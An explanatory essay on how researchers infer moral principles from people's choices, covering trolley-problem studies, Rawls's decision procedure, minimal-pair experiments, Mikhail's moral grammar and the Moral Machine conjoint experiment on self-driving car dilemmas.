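# Extracting moral principles from human choices in experiments

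## What it means to extract a moral principle from choices

Extracting a moral principle from choices means inferring a general rule that would produce those choices. Researchers describe a situation in which one person's interests conflict with another's, or set one up with real money, and ask people to choose. They then look for a rule, or a set of numerical weights, that reproduces the choices. Psychologists do this to learn how people think about right and wrong, and economists do it to measure how much people care about fairness. Some computer scientists do it to build software whose decisions the public could accept.

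An extracted moral principle is a general rule or set of weights that a researcher infers from people's answers, whether or not those people would state it. Cushman and Greene (2011) define an explicit moral principle as a general moral rule that someone can put into words and reason with consciously. They add that ordinary people's judgments sometimes follow a principle from philosophy or law that those people are unaware of. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) take linguistics as their model, where a speaker can tell a good sentence from a bad one without being able to state the grammar.

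The answers come in two forms. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy, made about a described or observed case. A moral choice is a selection between options that affect others, whether hypothetical or with real consequences. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, found that the two can differ. They gave 240 students a series of dilemmas about sacrificing one person for the good of a larger number, and after each one asked both "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?". On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some of them were ready to do what they had just called unacceptable. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, the gap reversed, and the students called the sacrifice acceptable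 38% of the time but said they would carry it out only 30% of the time. A principle fitted to the "Would you?" answers would therefore give family ties more weight than one fitted to the "Is it acceptable?" answers.

Psychologists have also measured different kinds of judgment under the single name "moral judgment". Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes calling something bad, calling it forbidden, calling it morally wrong, and blaming someone for it. Even small changes in wording matter. Survey respondents do not treat asking whether an act is permissible as equivalent to asking whether it is forbidden, although in formal logic an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.

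However it is worded, an extracted principle primarily supports a descriptive claim about how people choose, rather than a normative claim about how they ought to choose. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the two conflict. A German commission set up in 2016 to write ethical rules for self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. The survey findings can be accurate without showing that the commission's rule is wrong.

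### From scenario to rule

These studies tend to follow the same steps whatever the subject. The paper by Awad, Levine and colleagues uses donated kidneys as a running example, because there are always more patients than kidneys and someone has to choose who gets one. Researchers first ask members of the public which features of a patient should matter (such as urgency) and which should not (such as race). They then write descriptions of imaginary patients who differ in the features that should matter, show people two patients at a time, and ask who should get the kidney. From the answers, they compute a weight for each feature or look for a rule such as "most urgent first".

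Researchers then test the formula on pairs they didn't use to fit it, because a formula can match every answer it was fitted to and still fail to predict the next one. People also disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine different people's weights. A hospital can apply the result to real patients only after these steps.

Survey participants may not notice the problems a principle will cause when it is used. Ranking patients by general health could seem reasonable to all of them, but Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that it may push poorer patients down the list, because poverty tends to bring other illnesses with it. They also propose that researchers correct the weights using further experiments on what unbiased participants would choose. That may well be sensible, but a researcher who does it is improving people's choices as well as describing them.

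### The trolley problem

The best-known scenarios come from philosophy. Philippa Foot introduced one about a runaway tram in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson named it the trolley problem and wrote the versions that experimenters mostly use.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) includes two cases in which a bystander can save five people by causing one death. In the first, a trolley with no working brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. The bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the second, the bystander is on a footbridge above the track, next to a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it, which will kill him. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she had asked about the footbridge said the bystander may not push.

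Most people in larger samples agree with her. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave website visitors close versions of both cases. Counting only the first case each visitor saw, 89% said turning the train was permissible and 11% said shoving the man was. The gap therefore cannot come from people answering one case with the other in mind.

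The number of lives cannot explain the difference, since it is the same in both cases. One old idea is that the person who pushes the heavy man uses him as a means, while the person at the switch uses nobody. Thomson made this idea testable. An agent uses the one person to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had that person vanished just before the agent started. Without the man on the footbridge, the five could not be saved, but without the workman on the side track, they could still be saved and nobody would die. The principle "Do not use one person to save five" therefore fits both verdicts.

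The principle should fit those two cases, because anyone who proposes it already has them in view. Thomson tested it on a third case, in which the side track loops back and rejoins the main track. A trolley sent down the loop would come round and hit the five, except that the workman standing there is heavy enough to stop it. The bystander now needs the workman, because without him the five would die even if the bystander turned the trolley. Under the principle, the bystander must therefore leave the switch alone. Thomson could not accept that an extra bit of track made so great a moral difference, so she kept her verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley and gave up the principle.

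Her replacement has two parts. The bystander shifts an existing threat from five people to one, and does so by means that do not themselves infringe that person's rights. Turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his even if he lands unhurt.

Thomson relied on her own intuitions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to all three cases from 70,000 people through the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person at the switch, 72% on the loop and 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. Most respondents therefore agree with Thomson about the loop. But the nine-point gap between the switch and the loop suggests that using a person carries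 some weight in people's judgments even where it does not decide them. The principle fails as a flat prohibition in the loop case, but it may survive as one consideration with a modest weight.

The order of the three cases seems more stable than the percentages. Acceptance of pushing was 11% in one study and 51% in the other, but the two studies used different questions (whether the act is permissible, and what the man should do) and different participants. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen in recent decades, and note that about a third of their respondents were young, college-educated men.

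### Two rules for the same four choices

Researchers learn little from a verdict until they know which moral reason produced it. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* makes this point about brain-scanning studies, but the point holds generally. An invented example shows why. Maria has to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. She knows each patient's age and how many extra years of life the transplant would bring.

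| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Maria picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aged 30, gains 25 years | aged 60, gains 10 years | A |
| 2 | aged 45, gains 18 years | aged 70, gains 6 years | A |
| 3 | aged 25, gains 30 years | aged 50, gains 15 years | A |
| 4 | aged 55, gains 12 years | aged 65, gains 8 years | A |
| 5 | aged 35, gains 8 years | aged 58, gains 14 years | ? |

Maria might be following the rule "give the kidney to the younger patient" or the rule "give it to the patient who gains more years". Both rules match all four of her choices, and another hundred pairs of the same sort would not help distinguish them. A sample of real patients would not help much either if the younger ones usually have more years to gain, as one would expect. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to construct a pair like the fifth, in which the younger patient has a second illness and gains fewer years.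 Maria would give the kidney to A if she follows the first rule and to B if she follows the second.

Suppose Maria picks B. The youth rule is then finished as an account of her choices, but the other rule has not won outright. Let *a* be the weight she puts on each year by which A is younger than B, and *b* the weight on each extra year of life that A would gain over B. A's advantage is then

*a* × (years younger) + *b* × (extra years gained),

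and she picks A when this comes out above zero. In pair 1 it equals 30*a* + 15*b*, which is positive for any positive weights whatever, and the next three pairs are no more informative. In pair 5 A is 23 years younger but gains 6 years less, so A's advantage is 23*a* − 6*b*. Picking B means that this is negative, and so that *b* is more than about 3.8 times *a*. Maria may still care about youth. She just cannot care about it very much compared with years of life. (The first four rows also fit a much sillier rule, "always take the patient on the left", which is a good reason for experimenters to shuffle the positions.)

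### Rawls's procedure of 1951

None of this settles whose answers are worth fitting. The American philosopher John Rawls (1951) took up that question in his first paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which of several competing interests should come first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the paper grew out of his doctoral dissertation, in which he had turned from analysing moral concepts to characterising a general method of moral decision making.

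Rawls began by defining who counts as a competent judge. Such a person needs only normal intelligence and an average intelligent person's knowledge of the world, but must know the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means being guided by evidence, inclined to look for reasons on both sides, willing to reconsider, and aware enough of their own prejudices to allow for them. They must also be able to imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. Rawls deliberately left out the judge's beliefs about right and wrong, because if only people who already applied a certain principle counted as competent, their agreement with it would be no evidence in its favour.

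Rawls counted only some of a competent judge's verdicts, which he called considered judgments. The judge must not stand to suffer or gain from the verdict. The conflict must be real, not hypothetical, and preferably of a familiar kind. The judge must have looked into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. The judge must also feel certain of the answer without having reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way, and the rest do not know, none of their verdicts is a considered judgment.

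The next task is to find what Rawls called an explication, which is a set of principles that reproduces the considered judgments. Any competent person who deliberately applied the principles to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each one. The only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find a considered judgment that its principles contradict or leave undecided. Rawls also wanted the principles to be few, because having a separate one for every case would achieve nothing.

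For Rawls, fit is only the first of four tests a principle must pass before people have good reason to accept it. The second is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after criticising it in open discussion. The third is whether it can resolve questions that currently perplex people; his example is punishment. The fourth is whether, when the principle conflicts with a judgment, people sometimes decide on reflection that the judgment was mistaken. Rawls notes that people often blame others for traits those others could not have chosen to be without. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they hold, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. This readiness to revise either principles or judgments is an early form of what he later called reflective equilibrium, a state reached by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they cohere.

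Experimenters have kept some of Rawls's requirements and dropped many others. Hauser and colleagues recruited volunteers who had found their website. They excluded people who approved of a death that could have been avoided without harming anyone (2.7% failed this check) and six who answered in under four seconds. This screening is much looser than Rawls's. They also used the kind of artificial case that Rawls ruled out, because people have no personal attachment to an invented train, an experimenter can change one detail at a time, and the answers show whether other people share philosophers' intuitions.

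A website meets two of Rawls's conditions fairly well. Respondents neither suffer nor gain from their answers. When Hauser and colleagues asked respondents to justify their answers, most could not give a justification that accounted for them, so they were probably not deliberately applying a principle.

Rawls and psychologists also have different aims. Rawls said explicitly that an explication is not a theory of what causes people's judgments. It did not matter to him whether the judgments came from insight or emotion, as long as the principles would yield the same verdicts. Psychologists usually do want to find the cause. They can also learn from disagreement in a way that Rawls could not. In the website study, 56% of respondents thought it permissible to turn the train onto a man whose body would stop it. Rawls would have found no considered judgment to explicate in such evenly divided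 opinion, but an experimenter can change one detail of the case and see whether the percentage changes.

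## Testing one principle at a time with paired scenarios

In one story, a bystander named Ned can save five people by throwing a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where it will hit and kill a man whose body will stop it. Hauser and colleagues wrote a companion story in which Oscar has the same choice, but the man on the side track is standing in front of a heavy object. Ned needs the train to hit the man, whereas in Oscar's case the object would stop the train even if the man weren't there. Among people who read one of these stories first, 56% said Ned may throw the switch and 72% said Oscar may.

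The two stories form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one feature, so researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to that feature. To make such a pair, a researcher first states a candidate principle, in this case that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect. The researcher then writes two cases that differ only in that respect and compares the answers. Finally, the researcher repeats the comparison with quite different stories, because the result from any one pair might depend on something specific to the train stories.

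It is hard to write two cases that differ in only one respect. The most famous pair, the switch and the footbridge, differs in three. Whoever pushes the man uses him as a means, touches him, and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Any of these differences could explain the gap of 78 percentage points between the two cases in the website study. The stories of Ned and Oscar differ only in whether a person is used as a means, and the gap between them is 16 points. Most of the 78-point gap therefore seems to come from something other than using a person as a means, or from that combined with something else.

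Researchers also have to decide whether the same people should judge both scenarios in a pair. When people read about Ned and Oscar in one sitting, only 5.8% gave the two cases different verdicts, presumably because the texts look so alike that people repeat their first answer. Hauser and colleagues therefore compared the first answers of different people.

### Three principles in eighteen pairs

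Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote eighteen pairs, six for each of three principles:

- The action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
- The intention principle: harming someone as the means to a goal is worse than causing equal harm as a foreseen side effect.
- The contact principle: harming someone by touching them is worse than causing equal harm without touching them.

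They used "principle" to mean a single factor that consistently shifts people's judgments, without assuming anything about the mental process behind the shift.

The 332 participants were volunteers who had found the same website. Their average age was 37, 58% were men, and a quarter had some formal teaching in moral philosophy, surely a larger share than in the general public. Each read 32 scenarios and rated the main character's action on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

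Four of the scenarios involve a runaway boxcar. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows the boxcar enough to save five people. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling but doesn't, so he causes the harm by omission. Frank pushes the man with his own hands. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it, so the man's death does not help save the five. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, with Frank the contact principle, and with Dennis the intention principle.

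The table lists the results for all eighteen pairs by story name. The first number is how many points lower, on average, participants rated the case that is worse according to the principle. The number in brackets is Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varied from person to person.

| Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
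|---|---|---|
| Pond 1.69 (0.84) | Burning 1.12 (0.70) | Boxcar 1.07 (0.62) |
| Boat 0.98 (0.49) | Boxcar 0.50 (0.29) | Speedboat 0.89 (0.62) |
| Car 0.90 (0.50) | Shark 0.30 (0.16) | Foreseen burning 0.37 (0.30) |
| Ship 0.83 (0.41) | Speedboat 0.29 (0.25) | Intended burning 0.24 (0.17) |
| Boxcar 0.70 (0.34) | Switch 0.28 (0.15) | Aquarium 0.17 (0.12) |
| Switch 0.26 (0.13) | Chemical 0.24 (0.15) | Rubble 0.10 (0.07) |

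All eighteen differences went in the predicted direction, and all except the one for Rubble were statistically significant. But many were small. A gap of a quarter of a point can reach significance among 332 people even if most of them gave both cases the same rating, so the study does not show that most people follow each principle in each story. The effects also varied widely between stories. The action principle shifted ratings by an average of 0.89 points across six stories, with a range of 0.26 to 1.69, while the other two principles averaged slightly under half a point each.

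### Following a principle without being able to state it

After the ratings, participants saw some of the pairs again, side by side, with a reminder of which case they had rated more permissible, and had to explain why. The researchers asked only about pairs where a participant's ratings had followed the principle. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference that could account for the ratings, even one the researchers had not had in mind.

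By this generous standard, 81% of the explanations for action pairs were sufficient, compared with 60% for contact pairs and 32% for intention pairs. In another 22% of the explanations for intention pairs, participants said they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the two cases. In the earlier website study, 30% of the usable explanations for the switch and the footbridge were sufficient, compared with three out of 23 for Ned and Oscar. Exposure to moral philosophy raised the share for the first pair only from 27% to 41%.

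Choices can therefore reveal principles that self-report misses. If a researcher had only asked these participants for their moral principles, the answers would have revealed a good deal about actions and omissions but much less about means and side effects, even though both distinctions changed the ratings. This was a problem for researchers who followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg in studying moral development through the justifications people gave, because they assumed that people judge by the principles they cite.

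Cushman and colleagues say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it, because someone who explains a pair of ratings perfectly may have worked out the explanation on the spot by noticing how the two texts differ.

Most participants could identify the contact principle, but many did not endorse it. One wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Participants denied that there was a moral difference in 13% of their explanations for contact pairs, compared with 2% for action pairs. In 32% of the explanations for contact pairs, they said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or relied on facts that were not in the story.

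A principle like this is hard to classify. A purely descriptive account should include a weight on physical contact, because it would help predict the next rating. But a person who says they were fooled is treating their own rating as an error, and in Rawls's procedure that is a reason to drop the judgment and keep the rule. Or contact may just sound silly as a reason when the person has to write it down, and they would still object to the push tomorrow. We cannot tell from the ratings which of these readings is right. An experimenter would have to show people the principle, ask whether they accept it, and then see whether their answers to new cases change.

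### Moral grammar

These results fit the comparison with linguistics. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", though hardly anyone can explain why and nobody taught them the rule as children. Hauser and colleagues quote Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which compares the sense of justice to our sense of what is grammatical and says that explaining the sense of justice will probably require concepts well beyond everyday moral maxims.

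The legal scholar John Mikhail has worked this comparison out in the most detail. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) starts by asking what the mind must compute between reading a story and giving a verdict. The stories of Ned and Oscar don't use the words "means" or "side effect" or state what the bystander intends, so the reader has to supply all of this.

In Mikhail's model the reader does so in stages. They put the events in order of time and work out which event causes which. They mark the outcomes as good or bad, so that a death is bad and preventing one is good. They then infer what the agent intends, assuming, unless something suggests otherwise, that the agent is after the good outcome and not the bad one. Events on the causal path to the good outcome are means, and everything else the act brings about is a side effect. Finally they recognise certain events as legal wrongs.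 A train hitting a man who has not agreed to it, for instance, counts as battery. The result is a tree whose trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement up to the goal, with the side effects branching off. For the two bystanders it looks like this:

| | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | throws switch → train turns → train hits man → train slows → five escape | throws switch → train turns → train hits object → train slows → five escape |
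| Branch | man dies | train hits man → man dies |

Mikhail then applies two deontic rules, which are rules about what is forbidden, permitted or required. The first prohibits intentional battery, including battery that the agent knowingly causes. Throwing the switch would break this rule in both cases, since each bystander knows that the train will hit a man. The second rule, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise prohibited act if the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available. Both men meet the last two conditions, because five lives outweigh one and the only alternative is to let the five die. Whether they meet the first depends on whether the battery lies on the trunk. Oscar may throw the switch because the battery he would cause lies on the branch, but Ned may not because his lies on the trunk.

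A rule against intending battery distinguishes Ned from Oscar, but a rule against intending death would not, because the man's death is a side effect in both cases. Ned needs the man to stop the train, not to die, and his plan would still have worked if the man had walked away unhurt.

The two rules forbid Ned's act, yet 56% of respondents called it permissible. The model ranks the two cases correctly but gets the majority verdict on one of them wrong. Linguists usually handle such mismatches by separating competence (the rules a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker says when tired or distracted). Mikhail could do the same, but he would have to explain away a larger share of answers. English speakers agree almost unanimously about "than Joe's", so a linguist can treat the few exceptions as slips, which is much harder to do with 56% of answers.

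Hauser and colleagues also compare morality with language, but with a different emphasis. They suggest that all humans have the same basic moral principles and that each culture adjusts certain settings, or parameters. For example, killing is generally forbidden everywhere, but cultures differ over the exceptions. In the weak version of their idea, people must unconsciously analyse who did what to whom, and why, before they can feel or think anything about it. In the strong version, this analysis produces the verdict by itself, and emotion comes only afterwards.

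The strong version predicts that people with impaired emotions should judge normally, and the evidence so far counts against it. *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2011) describes six patients with damage to a brain region that links emotion to decision making. They were more willing than other people to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five, at least in dilemmas where healthy people disagree. A review in *Moral Nativism* (2017) also found little evidence that moral judgments follow a model of cultural settings, but it concluded that children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must somehow be prepared for them.

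### Hidden differences and convenient rules

A minimal pair isolates one principle only to the extent that nothing else differs between its two stories. Dennis diverts the boxcar and Evan does not, for example, and redirecting a threat was one of the rival explanations for the switch and footbridge cases. Even the Ned and Oscar texts differ slightly, since in Oscar's the driver faints and the train is rushing towards the five men. The best way to deal with such accidental differences is to test each principle with several pairs, because they should favour the principle in some pairs and count against it in others. The intention principle held in all six of its pairs.

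Repeating a comparison does not help when the same extra difference is present every time. Ned's plan works only if a man's body can stop a train, and some respondents did not believe it could. For them, Ned would be killing a man without saving anyone, which is a good reason to object whatever one thinks about using people. Oscar's plan relies on a heavy object instead. Hauser and colleagues excluded explanations that added assumptions of this sort, which removed 45 of the 68 explanations for Ned and Oscar.

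Cushman and colleagues think that many such explanations are excuses that people invent when they cannot account for their own ratings. They report that participants gave them after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged but only 5% of the action pairs, even though some of the same scenarios appeared in more than one kind of pair. This evidence is suggestive, but using a person as a tool raises the question of whether the tool will work, so one would expect more of these doubts about intention pairs even if every doubt were sincere. Experimenters could settle this fairly easily by asking participants how likely they think the plan is to succeed. The role of probability is still under discussion, and Mikhail (2013), in *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*, lists it among the questions he addresses in replying to commentators on his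 book.

Another worry is that a few stories about violent death are too narrow a sample to support general principles. Hauser and colleagues found the gap between the switch and the footbridge in all 36 demographic groups that were large enough to test, and the gap between Ned and Oscar in all 16. This is evidence that different people respond similarly to the same stories, but not evidence about how they respond to other stories.

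Critics may also suspect that Mikhail fitted his rules to verdicts he already knew. Philosophers had long discussed double effect using similar cases, and a rule with several clauses can fit a dozen verdicts without being the right one. This worry is weaker because Mikhail took his rules, and most of his cases, from areas of law such as criminal law and torts, which lawyers developed for other purposes. His model is also explicit enough to predict the verdict on a new case before anyone has answered it. He has to fix the tree in advance, though, because whoever draws it has some freedom over what to put on the trunk.

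A rule could pass all these tests and still not be the cause of people's judgments, like an explication in Rawls's sense. The philosopher Ron Mallon made this point in his commentary *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, and Hauser and colleagues accept it. They regard finding rules that fit the judgments as a first step towards finding the principles in people's heads. On whether the two are the same, they write, "At present we cannot say". They add that if the three principles are not specifically moral, they should also show up in non-moral judgments.

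Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people represent non-moral events, and that these representations help explain the moral judgments. For example, people may judge Ned more harshly because they see him as more of a cause of the death, even if they have no rule about means. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers the pattern well established but its cause disputed, and notes that most psychological theories treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind works.

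### When several principles apply at once

Real cases seldom differ in only one respect. Take the question of whether Jeff or Dennis behaved worse. Jeff only let the man fall, which favours him under the action principle, but he used the man to stop the boxcar, which counts against him under the intention principle. We can still compare the two men's ratings because the same people rated every scenario. Participants rated Jeff 0.70 points above Evan and Dennis 0.50 points above Evan, which puts Jeff 0.20 points ahead of Dennis.

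That answer holds only for the boxcar stories, where contact lowered the ratings by about twice as much as intention did (1.07 points against 0.50). In the burning stories, intention mattered at least three times as much as contact (1.12 points against 0.37 or 0.24). A ranking of the two principles based on only one kind of story would therefore be wrong for the other kind.

Subtracting one difference from another also gets less reliable when the two cases have less in common. Predicting how people would rate someone who pushes a man aside, and kills him as a side effect, means assuming that contact lowers ratings by the same amount whether or not the agent uses the victim. The burning stories slightly support this assumption, since contact lowered ratings by 0.24 points when the harm was intended and 0.37 when it was merely foreseen. But the assumption could easily fail elsewhere, for instance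 if pushing a man in order to use his body is worse than the separate effects of the two features would suggest. A pair that holds everything else fixed cannot reveal such combinations. To measure them, researchers have to vary several features within the same experiment, as they do in conjoint designs.

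## Measuring many features at once: the Moral Machine

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that vary at random on several features at once. A participant might choose whether to spare four children crossing the road on a red light or two pensioners crossing on a green one. We can learn little about age from that single choice, because number and legality differ too. But if a computer draws the features at random for thousands of choices, the groups of children will on average be about as large and as law-abiding as the groups of pensioners. Any difference in how often participants spare the two groups must then come from age.

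Market researchers have used such experiments for decades to find out what buyers want. They became popular in political science after *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed how to measure the effect of each feature without assuming a particular model of how people choose.

### The average marginal component effect

The quantity they introduced is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes, taken over all the other features. For the effect of being young rather than old, the formula is

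AMCE = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*Y*(young, *x*) − *Y*(old, *x*)]

Here *x* is one combination of all the other features, such as "four people, crossing illegally", and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the experiment produces it. *Y*(young, *x*) is the probability that people spare a young group with those other features, averaged over the participants and over the groups on the other side of the road. The sum runs over every possible *x*.

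*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers subtract one observed average from another instead of working through the sum. If participants spare 62% of the young groups and 38% of the old ones, the AMCE of youth is 0.24.

The term *p*(*x*) means that an AMCE describes people's choices within a particular mix of scenarios. An experimenter who changes the mix can get a different AMCE from the same people, even if none of them has changed their mind.

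### Thirteen accidents

The best-known moral conjoint experiment is the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars that also collected answers to the trolley cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Each session had 13 such accidents, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked.

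The groups contained one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The accidents were meant to test nine factors. Six concerned who the characters were: their species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

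The website did not draw all nine factors independently. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, each session had two accidents for each of the six character factors and one completely random accident. In an age accident, both groups had the same number of characters, and each younger character had an older counterpart of the same gender on the other side. Only the swerving, the passengers and the traffic lights varied freely, so the age accidents were fairly close to the minimal pairs of the previous section. Visitors hardly ever had to choose between one child and three pensioners, since only the random accident could produce that choice.

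These restrictions kept the scenarios realistic. A car that does nothing can have only one outcome, and a passenger cannot cross the road illegally. But some of the restrictions were optional, and these affect the results.

### Strong and weak preferences

All nine effects differed from zero. The table lists them from the largest to the smallest.

| Rank | Visitors tended to spare | Rather than |
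|---|---|---|
| 1 | humans | pets |
| 2 | more characters | fewer characters |
| 3 | the young | the elderly |
| 4 | pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally |
| 5 | people of higher status | people of lower status |
| 6 | the fit | the large |
| 7 | women | men |
| 8 | pedestrians | passengers |
| 9 | those who survive if the car stays on course | those who survive if it swerves |

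The effect of age was 0.49. Because a younger group always faced an older one, the two shares add up to 100%, so this effect means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older one about 25%. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, or a split of 53% to 47%. Most of the other effects were between these two. In individual countries, the effect of crossing legally ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.45, and that of being fit from roughly 0.05 to 0.25.

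Awad and colleagues suggest that the top three preferences could serve as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. But the ranking depends partly on the experiment's design. At first the website always put young against old and women against men. Later it added a small proportion of accidents with similar groups on both sides, such as young against young. Visitors have to decide these accidents on other grounds, and each young group survives half the time on average. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such accidents an equal share of the data would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the other three. Age would then have an effect of about 0.25 and would probably rank below crossing legally. They left these accidents out of the main results because they thought including them would make the comparison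 between factors unfair. That choice is reasonable, but it means the finding that people care more about sparing the young than sparing the lawful is about a set of accidents in which the ages always differed.

In completely random accidents with a single character on one side, replacing an adult with a girl raised the probability that visitors spared that character by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog and above the cat.

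An AMCE also requires that people's responses to a scenario not depend on when it appears in the session or which side of the screen each group is on. Awad and colleagues could check this because the website shuffled both. The effects were very similar in all 13 positions and on both sides. They were larger among visitors who opened a written description of the accident, presumably because some of the others had not recognised the small icons. The published effects may therefore be slightly too small.

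### Differences between people and countries

Visitors to the website chose to take part and were not typical of any country's population. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, Awad and colleagues compared visitors with census data on age, gender, income and education, then gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that a sixty-year-old woman who seeks out a website about self-driving cars chooses the same way as one who doesn't. Awad and colleagues did not reweight the data for other countries, and they advise policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

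Of the visitors, 492,921 completed an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics shifted any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. Men's inclination to spare female characters was 0.06 lower than women's, and an increase of one standard deviation in religiosity went with a 0.09 increase in the inclination to spare humans over pets. When Awad and colleagues split visitors into two groups by each characteristic, both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors. Men, for instance, also spared female characters more often than male ones. But these are group averages, so people within each group may still disagree a great deal.

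Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled the effects so that each one varied equally across countries, and then had an algorithm merge the most similar countries step by step into larger and larger clusters. Three large clusters emerged:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
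- An Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others. The preference for the young was much weaker there than elsewhere, and so was the preference for people of high status.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and several territories with historical ties to France. Respondents there had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for women and for the fit.

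The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for legal over illegal crossing were about equally strong in all three.

The clusters also appeared among visitors who had looked only at the pictures, so they do not seem to result from differences in language. They also match an established map of world cultures better than chance. When Awad and colleagues divided the data into nine clusters and paired each with one of the map's nine cultural groups, 54% of the countries belonged to the cultural group paired with their cluster, far more than in any of 1,000 random groupings. The fit is still loose, and one cluster puts Vietnam and Tunisia with the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States.

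The rescaling also makes countries look further apart than they are. National effects ranged from about 0 to 0.09 for staying on course and from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for sparing humans over pets. Yet both counted equally when the algorithm measured how similar countries were. The clusters mainly reflect differences in how strong each preference is. In nearly all countries, for example, respondents spared women more often than men, though by different margins.

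Some of the national differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Respondents in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between characters of high and low status. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know the causes. The first correlation may come from experience with rules that few people follow, in which case the answers would reflect local traffic as much as moral principles.

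### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, so those who thought a car should ignore whether people are men or women had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the website found preferences for inequality because its method was insensitive to preferences for equality.

In the main study, 2,352 people from the United States and the United Kingdom answered one general question for each factor. A randomly chosen half had two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. The answers from the two-option group resembled those in the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. In the three-option group, 97.9% chose equal treatment for gender and about 80%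 chose it for age. Equal treatment was this group's most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer lives.

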